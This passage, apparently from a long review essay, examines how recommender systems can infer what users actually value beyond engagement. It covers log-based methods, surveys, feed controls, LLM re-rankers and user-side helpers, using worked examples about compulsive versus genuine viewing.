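A more basic difficulty is that the proof shows how to separate a slow effect from a fast one, but not that the slow one is utility. It could be a habit, since habits can also fade slowly. If months of gossip clips have taught someone to open the app on every bus ride, the model may count the resulting visits as evidence that she values gossip. The model may also undervalue a very useful video that shows someone how to fix a tap in one minute, because it gives him no reason to return, while a padded series brings him back every evening.

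Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model and acknowledge that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their goals. They cite evidence that utility and long-term use tend to go together, and expect their method to be, on average, a better guide than engagement. That is plausible, but the exceptions may well include the heaviest users.

Other models of return timing have the same problem. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), users visit more often when the utility of what they consume exceeds a natural rate of decay, and less often when it doesn't. Their interest is modelled separately and falls with extended use. A platform that used this model to infer utility would also mistake a strengthening habit for better content.

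### Starting from one trusted signal

A platform might instead pick one reaction whose meaning it trusts, called an *anchor*, and use it to interpret the rest. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with Twitter's notifications about tweets. They chose the "See less often" button as the anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They did not choose favourites because people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

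A simplified version shows how the anchor helps. Suppose people press the button on 1% of notifications, and the researchers assume that half of all notifications are valued. Since nobody presses it on valued notifications, people must press it on 2% of the rest. Suppose they press it on 0.6% of the notifications whose tweets they lingered over. If lingering doesn't itself affect whether people press the button, then 0.6/2, or 30%, of those notifications were unwanted and 70% were valued. If people press it on 0.1% of the notifications whose tweets they replied to, then 95% of those were valued. A different guess about the overall share of valued notifications would change these percentages but not their order.

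This simple version failed on the real data, where it put the probability that a user valued a notification she had clicked at an impossible −1.19. The researchers found that people often open a tweet before deciding to complain about it, so opened tweets get more complaints for reasons other than their value. In the invented example, a complaint rate of 3% among opened tweets would imply that 150% of them were unwanted.

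The researchers replaced it with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which behaviours depend on which others. They first included only necessary steps, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. Then they added links from clicking and opening to the complaint button. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification after each behaviour, compared with 0.5 before any behaviour:

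| Behaviour | Without the added links | With the added links |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Favourited | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Lingered for over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |

The second column of estimates is more believable overall, and the model learned some sensible distinctions. For example, a long stay in the app was stronger evidence of value when the notification had brought the user there than when she was already using Twitter. But adding two links changed lingering from evidence against value into nearly conclusive evidence for it, stronger than favouriting or retweeting. That is probably wrong, because a user might also spend 20 seconds looking at a tweet that horrifies her.

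The new links also required estimates of how often people click on notifications they value and on those they don't. To get these, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with those Twitter's algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They warn that this method is rough, because an algorithm trained to get clicks may attract more of them for reasons unrelated to value. The estimates therefore depend partly on the existing algorithm having found things people value.

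Milli, Belli and Hardt built their measure to differ from engagement, so they don't judge it by engagement. They checked whether the relationships between its estimates made sense, and suggest comparing the estimates with survey answers as a further test. Even a perfectly estimated model would treat the clips Colin can't resist as valued if he never presses "See less often" on them.

### Learning what each user's reactions mean

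The same reaction can mean different things from different people. *Interaction-grounded learning* is meant to work out what each person's reactions mean without a list of which ones are good. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) applies it to recommendations. The method uses the user, the item and the reaction to estimate whether the user was satisfied, indifferent or dissatisfied.

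Suppose an app shows one user ten posts in random order, and she likes only the one about cooking. She clicks on that post and scrolls past the rest. An observer who doesn't know which post is on her screen would give the cooking post a 10% chance of being there before she reacts. That chance rises to 100% if she clicks and falls to zero if she scrolls past, which leaves the other nine posts at about 11% each. Another user clicks on all ten posts but sends only the one he likes to a friend. His clicks leave every post at 10%, so the method learns to ignore them and to treat sending as the meaningful reaction.

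The method counts a reaction as meaningful if knowing it more than doubles the probability that a particular item was shown. The researchers chose this threshold because they assume that users are indifferent to more than half of what they would see at random. Under that assumption, learning that a user was indifferent can't more than double the probability of any item, so a larger increase must come from satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

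In a simulation with 100 users and 100 kinds of signal, half the users gave every signal the opposite of its usual meaning. The method sorted both the users and the signals into the correct groups. It assumes that a reaction perfectly reveals the user's state, and that a user in a given state reacts the same way to every item.

The second assumption fails if one of the ten posts contains a poll. A vote can come only from that post, so it raises the post's probability from 10% to 100%, even if the user voted out of boredom. The method would treat the vote as a strong reaction, and as satisfaction unless something marked it as negative.

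To mark negative reactions, the designer supplies a "definitely negative" signal, such as a dislike button, and estimates what share of dissatisfied users will press it. If that share is a quarter, each press counts as −4, compared with +1 for satisfaction. The designer has to choose the share because the method doesn't learn it from the log.

*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes the general problem as intractable without further assumptions. It gives the first guarantees for the personalised version with two states, satisfied and not satisfied. The algorithms' average loss per recommendation, compared with the best policy available to them, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of recommendations, so halving the loss takes about eight times as many recommendations.

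The guarantee requires that users be satisfied with fewer than half of the available items on average, and that at least one item satisfy each user often enough. Suppose a user who sees each of ten items once is satisfied twice on average. Her best item must then satisfy her more than 25% of the time. If she instead liked nine of the ten, her disappointment with the tenth would be the rare reaction that identified an item, and the method could wrongly label it as satisfaction.

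None of these conditions separates value from temptation. If Colin responds strongly to a gossip clip and doesn't press dislike, interaction-grounded learning will classify him as satisfied. It can recognise how he personally reacts to that clip, but it has no separate state for being unable to resist it.

### Language models as judges of logs

A language model can read a user's history as text and suggest why the user acted that way. The system in *Behavior Latticing* does something similar with people's computer use. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (Ziabari, Chan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a convincing explanation of a log may be poor evidence.

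Researchers gave a capable language model the viewing histories of Netflix users and a row of titles from each user's home page. In each of 1,246 cases, they asked it to argue first that the user would play something from the row, and then that the user would skip it. They discarded cases in which either argument misdescribed a title or invented something about the user, which left 77% of the cases.

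In one case, the argument for playing was based on the light-hearted films the user had watched recently, and the argument for skipping was based on her longer history of intense, emotional ones. She skipped the row, but both arguments fitted her history. Nearly all of the surviving disagreements were about choices like this, such as whether to emphasise recent or long-term tastes, or comfort or novelty. The result shows that the same accurate facts can support opposite predictions. It doesn't show that the model would contradict itself unprompted, because the researchers had asked for both arguments.

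Better instructions helped a smaller model only a little. Asking it to reason before answering improved its prediction score by 4%, on a measure that gives equal weight to plays and skips. Asking it for specific evidence from the history lowered the score by 26%, and the model then predicted plays 24 times as often as skips, although the data had equal numbers of each.

The researchers first trained the small model on arguments that matched what users had done, then on pairs of matching and opposing arguments so that it would prefer the matching one. This training improved the score by 32% and made the model about as accurate as Netflix's existing system, which relies on many hand-designed inputs. The trained model also produces explanations people can read.

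But the training rewards arguments that predict whether people will play something. Suppose Colin watched eleven clips after midnight. From that record, a language model could generate an argument that he loved them, because he finished every one, or that he couldn't stop, because he was still watching so late. Both explanations predict that he will watch a twelfth, so training on plays doesn't favour either. Ziabari and colleagues mention other work in which language models given a profile of the user approximated people's ratings of recommendations. Ratings could help decide between the two explanations, but the platform would have to ask users for them.

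### What a log can and cannot check

A log can reveal some errors in these methods. The negative probabilities at Twitter showed that the first model was wrong, and return times can show whether two fading effects fit the data better than one. But if Agarwal and colleagues had called the slow effect "habit" instead of "utility", their model would predict exactly the same visits. So although the log can support separating the two effects, it doesn't show which of them a platform should maximise.

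Agreement between methods may not help much either. If Colin reacts strongly to a gossip clip and never complains about it, the anchor method and interaction-grounded learning will both count it as something he values, because both treat temptation without complaint as value. Return timing could give a different result because it has a separate term for impulse, so comparing it with either of them would be a better test.

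If a platform's assumption is roughly right, these methods let it use billions of existing records to estimate value for items that no survey has covered. This is much better than treating every click as a like. To check the assumption, the platform needs evidence from outside the log, such as a modest sample of users' own judgements of the same sessions.

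## Asking the person

A helper that can't tell from the log what its user wants can ask her. Suppose it can show each user one of two feeds. Feed X is worth 7 to half of users and −3 to the rest, while feed Y is worth 1 to everyone. Both groups watch feed X for the same amount of time, so the log doesn't show who belongs to which. Without asking, the helper should show everyone X, for an average value of 2. If it asks each user which feed suits her better and she answers truthfully, half get a feed worth 7 and half get one worth 1, for an average of 4. The question is therefore worth asking as long as the effort of answering it lowers that average by less than 2.

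A question is worth less when the helper already has a good idea of the answer. If 90% of users liked feed X, the average would be 6 without asking and 6.4 with asking, so users would be worse off if the bother of answering outweighed this 0.4 gain. But a user may have to answer only once for the helper to use her answer many times. If her taste in feeds stays the same for 30 evenings, a question worth 2 an evening is worth 60 in total.

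Mistaken answers also make a question less valuable. Suppose the two groups are equal again and each answer is right 80% of the time. The average is then 3 instead of 4. If answers are right only 60% of the time, they still carry a little information, but the question is worth nothing because a user who says she prefers Y would do just as well on average with X.

Now suppose everyone who likes feed X says so, but half of the people who dislike it also say they like it, perhaps because it is full of serious documentaries. The average is again 3. Repeating the question won't help much, because people who want to seem serious will probably give the same answer each time.

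Experiments in *Act or Clarify?* (2026) suggest that people weigh uncertainty against cost similarly when deciding whether to ask a question before acting. The model that fitted their choices uses *expected regret*, which is how much worse the best guess would be, on average, than a choice made with full knowledge. In the example, half the users dislike X and each loses 4 if everyone is shown it, so the expected regret is 2, the same as the value of a truthful answer. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models the same decision for a language model that has information about users' general preferences but not the current user's, and whose users dislike answering questions.

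### Surveys after a session

Surveys produce far less data than logs, so a platform can't easily use them to judge every change. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out whether the platform's content is more like junk food or more like salad. If changes that lengthen sessions tend to lower people's ratings, the platform may need to rely less on engagement. If ratings rise as well, it can make full use of its behavioural data.

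Ratings can also distinguish Ruth from Colin, which session lengths alone can't do. Suppose both of them rate each session when it ends, and their ratings are correct on average. The session model then gives these figures:

| Items in the session | Ruth's average utility | Colin's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 14.5 | −1.5 |

When Ruth has a long session, it is usually because she stayed interested. When Colin has one, it is usually because he couldn't stop.

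Theorem 5.1 in the paper gives the general rule. If span is higher than moreishness, utility rises with session length once sessions are long enough, and from the start if an average item is worth more than twice the time it takes (v > 2W). If moreishness is higher, utility falls once sessions are long enough, and from the start if v < 2W. If the two are equal, utility rises with length only if v > 2W. Colin's ratings rise a little and then fall, which Kleinberg and colleagues would read as a sign of content with high value and high moreishness.

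The theorem assumes that every session comes from the same p, q and v. If a platform pools the ratings of equal numbers of Ruths and Colins, the average utility is 2 for sessions of one item, 4 for five and 6.5 for ten. Because the average rises steadily, the platform would conclude that longer sessions are better and overlook the Colins, who are half of its users. To find them, it would have to compare ratings within groups of similar people or similar content.

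A platform can also ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare that with how long they stayed. The difference is known as *regretful use*. In the session model it is the overrun, so if Colin says that on average he watches three more items than he wants, the platform can infer that p is 0.75.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn against trying to minimise this gap. Someone who never opens the app has no regretful use. In the earlier example where value rose with moreishness, the user's utility peaked at p = 0.5, when she watched one unwanted item per session on average. Removing that item would have lowered her utility from 5 to 4.

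### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

Platforms can't survey everyone about everything, so they train models to predict the answers. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer, two researchers who wrote a paper on this practice with Tom Cunningham and others. The paper grew out of a day-long, off-the-record workshop with people from eight platforms. It lists about 20 propositions with the public evidence for each, including some from documents that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked. Stray describes the paper as a record of the industry's conventional wisdom, which few outsiders had seen.

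According to Stray, the companies ask some users what they thought of an item, then train a model on the answers. YouTube has asked whether a video was informative, inspiring, funny or misleading. When the system ranks posts for another user, it predicts how that user would answer about each one. Predicting an answer uses the same technology as predicting a click, but the company can write the question to measure what it cares about.

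The accuracy of a predicted answer is limited by the records used to predict it. Suppose a platform surveys a sample of users like Ruth and Colin and trains a model to predict their answers from session length alone. For a ten-item session, the model will predict a utility of 6.5 for both, although the true values are 14.5 for Ruth and −1.5 for Colin. The prediction improves if the model also uses data that differ between them, such as the kind of content or a few of each person's past answers.

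People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. If half of users are satisfied, and 10% of satisfied users answer but only 2% of dissatisfied ones do, 83% of the answers will come from satisfied users. Sending ten times as many surveys would not change that percentage.

The workshop paper also defines *quality* as a rating of an item that doesn't depend on who sees it, such as whether it is clickbait. Stray says that low-quality items often get high engagement, but that giving more weight to quality tends to keep users for longer. In 2019 Facebook tested removing its quality scores from the ranking, and people used the site less. Iyer, who worked at Meta, says the benefits of such scores took two years to appear, which makes the scores hard to defend to a team whose current figures they hurt.

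This suggests that companies could serve users better without losing them. But the test judged the scores by how much people used Facebook, and more use can come from habit. Stray claims only that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it.

In *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) use this kind of evidence to advise lawmakers and companies. Their expert group, which included Stray, Iyer and Narayanan, argues that today's default feeds and chronological ones are not the only options. The group would treat a survey answer or a long comment as a stronger signal than passive scrolling. It also cites a 2018 note by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote that people engage more with posts close to breaking the rules "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

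The group's main recommendations are that platforms should:

- publish the data and weights behind their rankings, the measures they use for long-term value to users, and the measures they use to judge their product teams
- offer a choice of recommender systems, with at least one that aims at long-term value, and honour the preferences users set
- give minors a system of that kind by default, or an unpersonalised one if the platform doesn't know enough about what serves them
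- run *holdout experiments*, which shield some users from design changes for at least 12 months, then publish the results and let independent auditors check them

A year-long experiment can detect effects, like the one at Facebook, that a two-week test would miss. But it still needs a measure of long-term value other than how many people keep visiting.

### Optimising for judgement on reflection

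Platform surveys mostly ask for a quick reaction. In *Optimizing the news feed*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2016) went further, proposing that a platform find out what users want to see when they think about it, train a model to predict those judgements, and rank the feed by its predictions instead of by engagement. For the woman watching clips in bed, the model would predict what she would say about a clip after some thought, rather than whether she would finish it. Vendrov and Nixon use a similar standard.

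Some critics objected that Facebook cared mainly about revenue and would follow users' considered wishes only when that cost it little. Christiano thought that public image and engineers' views would move companies towards what he proposed anyway. He also expected that such services would eventually maximise total welfare and take a share of it as payment. One critic replied that in many standard economic models, such as that of a monopoly, the market outcome does not maximise total welfare.

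Other objections apply even to a company that means well. Facebook already had a panel of users who judged the quality of their feeds, and it had concluded that no single source of data covered everything, so it tested each change against several measures. Ranking by each person's wishes might also narrow what people see, as it did when Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by their readers' answers. A former Facebook employee raised the problem of feeds changing what their users care about.

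Reflection is also slow. A person may need an hour to judge a long article carefully, and a model may need many thousands of these judgements. A platform could collect many quick judgements and a few slow ones, and train a model to predict the slow ones from the quick ones. This would work well if the two differ in a regular way, for example if people always rate gossip lower the next day, but less well if people change their minds for reasons that the model has no data on.

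Christiano expected Facebook and similar products to move gradually in this direction over the following decade. They have partly done so, and several now predict survey answers and use them in ranking. But Iyer said in 2024 that engagement still dominated, and the surveys he and Stray describe cover single items or general experience, so the answers fall short of considered judgements.

### Telling the feed what to show

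The platform decides what to ask in a survey, while a control lets the user say what she wants when she wants to. But Stray says that only 1% or 2% of people use such controls. A small X on each post does better because it is always visible and takes one tap. He says that pressing it is strongly correlated with what people would say about the post in a survey.

Language models let platforms accept requests in ordinary words. In December 2025 Instagram began showing users the topics behind their video recommendations and letting them edit the list. In February 2026 Threads, another Meta app, began letting users ask for more or less of something by writing a post that begins "Dear Algo". If people use these features as rarely as they used earlier ones, the default ranking will still determine what nearly everyone sees.

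Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, show how a request can enter an ordinary ranking formula. They add one term to the usual weighted sum:

score = engagement score + w × (how well the item fits the request).

Suppose a user asks for no war films. A war film has an engagement score of 0.8 and a fit of 0, and a comedy has an engagement score of 0.5 and a fit of 0.9. If w, the weight on fit, is 0.5, the comedy wins by 0.95 to 0.80. If w is 0.2, the war film wins by 0.80 to 0.68, and the user will think the system ignored her. Platforms usually choose such weights by experiment. A team that judged those experiments by engagement would let requests count only as far as they raised engagement. The paper mentions that a platform could let users set the weight themselves.

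Asking a language model to judge every item for every request would take far too much computing, since a platform may have billions of items. The researchers instead had a language model score films against simulated requests, and used 220,000 of these examples to train a faster system. That system converts each item into a list of numbers in advance, converts each new request into another list, and estimates how well they match by multiplying the two lists. A request for "movies with a green ogre" returned two *Shrek* films, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*.

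In a study of 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, each person spent eight minutes looking for films with only genre and decade filters, and another eight minutes with both the filters and written requests. On a seven-point scale, they rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 with requests and 3.2 without. Satisfaction with the recommendations was 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without. The effort they reported did not increase significantly with requests, and they marked about the same share of films as interesting, 16% with requests and 14% without.

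These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group of film enthusiasts who rated the recommendations before watching them. A person who asks for serious documentaries and is pleased to see them recommended may still not enjoy watching one. One participant chose to say less than she could have because she didn't "want to just be given exactly what I want".

### How much to say

A long, precise request takes effort, while a vague one leaves the user to search through more results. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model this trade-off for an assistant that shares the user's goal. The user sends a noisy message about her taste, the assistant replies with n suggestions, and she picks the best. Her payoff is

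match − λc × (information in the message) − λs × log n.

λc and λs are the costs of communicating and of searching. The match depends on how closely the chosen product agrees with her taste across many features.

The best policy depends on how the assistant draws up its list. If it picks products at random according to how likely each is to be her favourite, it is often best for her to describe part of what she wants and choose among several suggestions that differ in the rest. In the paper's example with 15 features, the best list has 15 items. If the assistant instead favours products that match her message by the ideal amount, she does better still. She should then rely entirely on either describing or searching, whichever takes less effort.

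That second result probably depends partly on the logarithm, which makes choosing from 1,024 items only ten times as much effort as choosing from two. If every extra item instead takes the same effort to look at, a mixture of describing and listing is best again. Suppose a product has ten yes-or-no features, and the user spends 0.5 units of effort describing each feature and 0.1 looking at each item on a list. If she describes all ten features, her total effort is 5.1. If she describes seven and the assistant lists the eight remaining combinations, it is 4.3. If she describes none, she has to look at 1,024 items, and the total is over 100.

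Dong and colleagues also assume that users recognise the best item when they see it. Colin might instead pick the most tempting one, in which case a longer list could make things worse.

### When the user doesn't know yet

People often can't say what they want because they haven't thought about it or don't know enough. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth. Lug depth is the depth of the tread, and it affects what ground she can walk on safely, but asking her which depth she prefers won't help.

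A product's features can be divided into three kinds by what a person needs to form a preference. For *search* features, such as price, asking her is enough. For *experience* features, she needs to see examples. For *credence* features, such as the difference between two fabrics, she needs an explanation. The same feature may fall into different categories for different people.

To test this, the researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Nobody could state a preference about all ten straight away. People stated a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures don't show whether people would have stood by what they wrote.

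The same paper introduces CoShop, a benchmark in which an AI assistant must find one particular item for a simulated shopper. Each shopper starts out aware of only a few of her preferences: for clothes, on average, about 4 of the 37 features that matter. The assistant can talk to her for up to five turns, then searches a catalogue and recommends five items. A language model playing the shopper picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by then.

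The researchers tested five models and report a highest accuracy of 56%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on clothes. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had the best results for films (46%) and books (20%). The main difficulty was learning the preferences, not searching. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3% when it received all the preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to draw them out in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57% when a question could reveal any preference, but 27.7% when some preferences could be revealed only through examples or explanations.

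The assistants typically asked six to ten questions per conversation but almost never explained anything. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked the shopper to confirm something she had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of the items it showed with complete ones, its average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Giving assistants the shopper's past purchases or ratings brought no significant benefit.

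More recent models may well do better, and some of the low scores may come from the test itself, because the program that worked out which features an assistant had asked about was right only 74% of the time. The definition of success is a more important limitation here. For clothes, the right answer is the last thing a real customer bought, so the benchmark assumes that she bought what suited her and uses revealed preference to judge how well an assistant goes beyond revealed preference.

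The benchmark also gives each shopper a fixed set of preferences to discover, although in the theory behind it, people partly construct their preferences as they learn. A helper that explains lug depth may show a hiker what she needs, but one that explains only the features of expensive boots could persuade her to want those, and her answers afterwards might sound just as sincere.

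## Helpers that work on the user's side

A person who distrusts a platform's ranking can install software on her own computer that rearranges the feed. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that it wouldn't be enough for the maker of such a *user-side helper* to earn nothing from advertising and care only about her. They imagine a browser plug-in that re-ranks content according to the user's activity. Like the platform, it observes how long a session lasts but not how much she valued it, so it too is likely to treat longer sessions as better. Without further information, they conclude, the plug-in "will be forced to simply prioritize content that leads to higher engagement".

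Suppose the plug-in can fill her feed with either gossip clips or science videos. She watches an average of five gossip clips per session (p = 0.75, q = 0.5) but only four science videos (p = 0, q = 0.75). If v is 3 and W is 1 for both, a session of gossip is worth 1 to her and a session of science videos is worth 8. The plug-in picks gossip because its only data is how many she watches of each.

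A plug-in could ignore its user's activity and show posts in date order, but it would then be following a rule somebody chose for it instead of learning what the user wants. A plug-in that does learn has only one person's records, while the platform can compare millions of users and experiment on them. Replacing the platform's ranking with a plug-in may remove a conflict of interest, but it also adds noise to the estimate of what the user wants.

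### Re-ranking from watch history alone

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing such a plug-in. The researchers used YouTube viewing records that Nielsen, a media monitoring company, had collected from American adults. Automated accounts replayed the viewing to recover the 30 suggestions beside each video. A language model then read summaries of ten videos a person had watched in a row and re-ranked the suggestions to match them. The researchers prepared 9,848 of these ten-video sessions from 97 people and focused on those with right-leaning histories because few were left-leaning.

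They measured how often a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one that was neither. In YouTube's own order this happened 48% of the time, about as often as in a random order. They tried two instructions on three models:

| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the watch history | 61% | 50% | 62% |
| Match it, but broaden the range of views and demote extreme content | 43% | 24% | 29% |

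With the simple instruction, two of the three models moved extreme material up the list, although neither benefited from longer viewing. The longer instruction reversed this. It made the lists match what people went on to watch less closely, but still at least as closely as YouTube's order did.

The models weren't set up to maximise viewing time, and nobody asked the viewers what they wanted, so the study doesn't show that the simple instruction harmed anyone. The labels were also rough, since human judges disagreed with 38% of those that marked a video as conspiratorial or extreme. But the results do support Kleinberg and colleagues' emphasis on further information, because the improvement came from telling the models what to avoid, which the watch history didn't contain.

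### What a helper can learn from the whole screen

A platform mostly records what people do on its own site. A helper that runs on the user's computer can follow her from one site to another. It can record that she wrote a message and never sent it, or that she closed a video and went straight back to an overdue report. It can also record that she installed a site blocker, which is probably a considered choice, like keeping only small bags of Doritos in the pantry. In the session model, this information gives the helper some indication of what else she could be doing with her time, but not of how much that is worth to her.

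The helper still sees only behaviour, which it has to interpret. Suppose half of a user's sessions overrun, and she goes straight back to unfinished work after 60% of those sessions and 30% of the others. Seeing her return to work should raise the helper's estimate of the probability that the session overran from 50% to 67%. A helper that reversed the two percentages would lower its estimate to 33%, and nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer that sees everything she does.

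Zhao and colleagues built their system for inferring motives into an agent called Dawn, which takes screenshots as a person types and clicks. In their studies, it did this for at least four days. Dawn uses these motives to decide what help to offer. For example, one person writing a project report tended to switch to social media when the work felt uncertain. An agent with information only about the task offered to outline the report, while Dawn offered to divide the work into small steps with scheduled breaks.

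In the test with 12 participants, Dawn's offers averaged 4.60 on a scale from 1 to 7 for addressing underlying needs, and the other agent's averaged 3.84. Both averaged 4.87 for immediate usefulness. Dawn completed only 72% of the offers the researchers tried, and participants rated the quality of the work slightly below neutral.

Some of Dawn's inferences were wrong. It inferred that one participant's cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and that this was bad for him. He agreed about the tension but not that it was bad. Screen activity can show that two activities compete for someone's time without showing which one he ought to give up. Another participant said that several inferences didn't fit her because Dawn had observed her only during spring break.

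Other participants were impressed, and one thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion. But people readily accept fairly general descriptions of their personality as accurate, so recognising oneself in a description is weak evidence that it is right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an outside observer will always lack some context, and suggest that users help form the inferences.

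### Ranking by stated values

The plug-in argument applies only to helpers that rely on a user's activity, so it doesn't apply when she tells the helper what she wants. Platforms have begun to accept such requests themselves, but browser extensions can act on them without the platform's agreement.

Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, describe an extension for X that lets people rank posts by 78 values, such as "Wisdom", "Cheerful" and "Tolerance". The researchers took the values from six published frameworks. A user gives each value she cares about a weight between −1 and 1. The extension scrolls through her recommended feed in the background to collect about 70 posts, and a language model rates how strongly each post expresses each chosen value, from 0 to 2. The score is then

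score = Σ (ratingᵢ × weightᵢ).

If she gives "Wisdom" a weight of 1 and "Spam, Reposts, Bots" a weight of −0.5, a post that is very wise (2) and slightly spammy (1) scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. X's formula is also a weighted sum, but it adds up predictions of what she will do, while Alexandria adds up descriptions of the post using weights she chooses.

In a test on 12 of the values, the model agreed with human raters 81% of the time on whether a post expressed a value at all. Ten of the 12 people interviewed preferred the full library to a list from a single framework. One interviewee saw a lot of political posts after setting their values, and had to work out which value was responsible before they could get rid of them. People may therefore need to try out a value before they know what choosing it will do.

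Kolluri and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 257 people re-ranked their own feeds for ten minutes. People with the full library of 78 values most often asked for more "Knowledge, informativeness". But the weight people gave a value depended on what else was on the list. "Equality" got an average weight of 0.50 when people had only the framework it came from, and 0.07 when they had the full library. The researchers think the longer list let people be more precise, for example by choosing "Tolerance" or "Care, compassion, empathy" instead. That is plausible, but a helper still can't treat a weight as a fixed fact about the person.

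*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model rates each post from 0 to 6 on every value. If one user gives "Caring" a weight of 1 and another gives it −1, a post rated 6 on Caring scores 6 for the first user and −6 for the second.

Two experiments tested whether people could recognise the result. In one, 141 people saw two unlabelled versions of their own X feed and had to say which contained more of a value they held strongly. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They picked out their own feed 73% of the time if they had changed one slider and 62% if they had changed more than one.

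Among people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order of posts had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1). The researchers take this as a sign that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But shuffling the posts at random would also give a correlation close to zero, so the figure shows only that the two orders differ. The experiments measured whether people recognised their feeds and how much effort the sliders took, but not whether they were glad to have read the posts.

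A post can also express a value without helping the reader. For example, Colin could ask for posts about self-discipline and still stay up until two in the morning reading them.

### Finding what the platform left out

Both extensions can only rearrange posts that X has already selected, largely for engagement. *AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) tries to get around this by having a language model explore the site. The user states a requirement, such as an even mix of old and new films. The model starts from the platform's ten suggestions on an item's page and opens whichever looks most useful for meeting it. It adds the suggestions on that page to its pool, repeats until it has opened eight pages, and then picks the best ten items it has found.

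Sato tested this on stored data about films, music and household products, with 100 users for each and a simulated platform:

| Measure | Platform's ten items | AgentRecommender's ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Lists with five films from before 1990 and five later ones | 0% | 68% |
| Lists with five cheaper and five dearer products | 16% | 64% |
| Average number of film genres | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Average number of music genres | 2.5 | 4.3 |

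An earlier system that only reordered the platform's ten-item list got exactly the same scores as the platform, because the list still contained the same items. Even with more pages to explore, AgentRecommender's success rate on prices levelled off at only around 60%, because the model had to guess each price from the product's name.

The scores measure whether a list met the requirement, not whether anyone would have enjoyed the films. Release dates and prices are also easy to check afterwards. If a user asked for films she would be glad to have watched, neither the model nor the researcher would have correct answers to check the list against.

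### Agents that browse and shop

Some helpers, called *browser-using agents*, do the clicking themselves. OpenAI's Operator, for example, follows an instruction by opening pages, filling in forms or comparing products. Yun and Jang (2025), in *Interaction-Driven Browsing*, point out that most of these agents carry out one instruction and stop, whereas people often start with a vague goal and work out what they want as they look around. They propose that the agent suggest the next step, such as visiting more shops or comparing the products it has found, and let the user direct it. Yun and Jang, who both work in industry, did not test this proposal in an experiment.

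An agent that learned to shop by copying its user could make mistakes even if the user had perfect self-control. People usually stop looking once they find something good enough, because looking takes effort. Suppose each further shop has a 10% chance of saving a woman $20, worth $2 on average, and visiting it takes effort she values at $3. She is right to stop. But if an agent can check another shop for her for 10 cents, it should keep looking. Her browsing history shows only when it made sense for her to stop, so an agent that copied it would stop too early.

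Her approval of the result also doesn't mean it was the best one available. If she accepts the first pair of boots the agent finds, they were probably good enough, but she may not know what else she could have bought. The agent would have to show her some alternatives to find out how much better she could have done.

### Whose objective the helper pursues

Researchers can use an extension on someone's computer to pursue aims that she didn't choose. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a six-month experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. An extension based on a technique by Piccardi and colleagues intercepted the top 30 to 50 items on each platform and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, delete or add posts. The researchers assigned each person to one of five alternative rankings or to the platform's default. They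 had invited proposals for new rankings, and expert judges selected those that seemed practical and likely to benefit society.

The researchers say the experiment reduced polarisation without sacrificing engagement. It appears to be the experiment that Stafford discusses, which had mixed effects on engagement. The experiment is good evidence that outsiders can change a feed for months without the platform's help. But reducing polarisation was the researchers' goal, and a participant might have preferred something else, such as more football.

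The experiments in which people chose their own values lasted a single sitting, so they can't show what would happen over months. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues call for a longer study of whether people would keep choosing feeds based on those values over the usual feeds.

A helper that follows only its user's instructions still needs a rule for when to follow them. People in the Alexandria experiment re-ranked their feeds about seven times in ten minutes, which is a sensible way to learn how the weights work. But if Colin can change his weights at any time, he can impulsively override at midnight the settings he chose earlier. A delay before changes take effect would help him keep to his plan, but it would annoy someone who had simply changed her mind.

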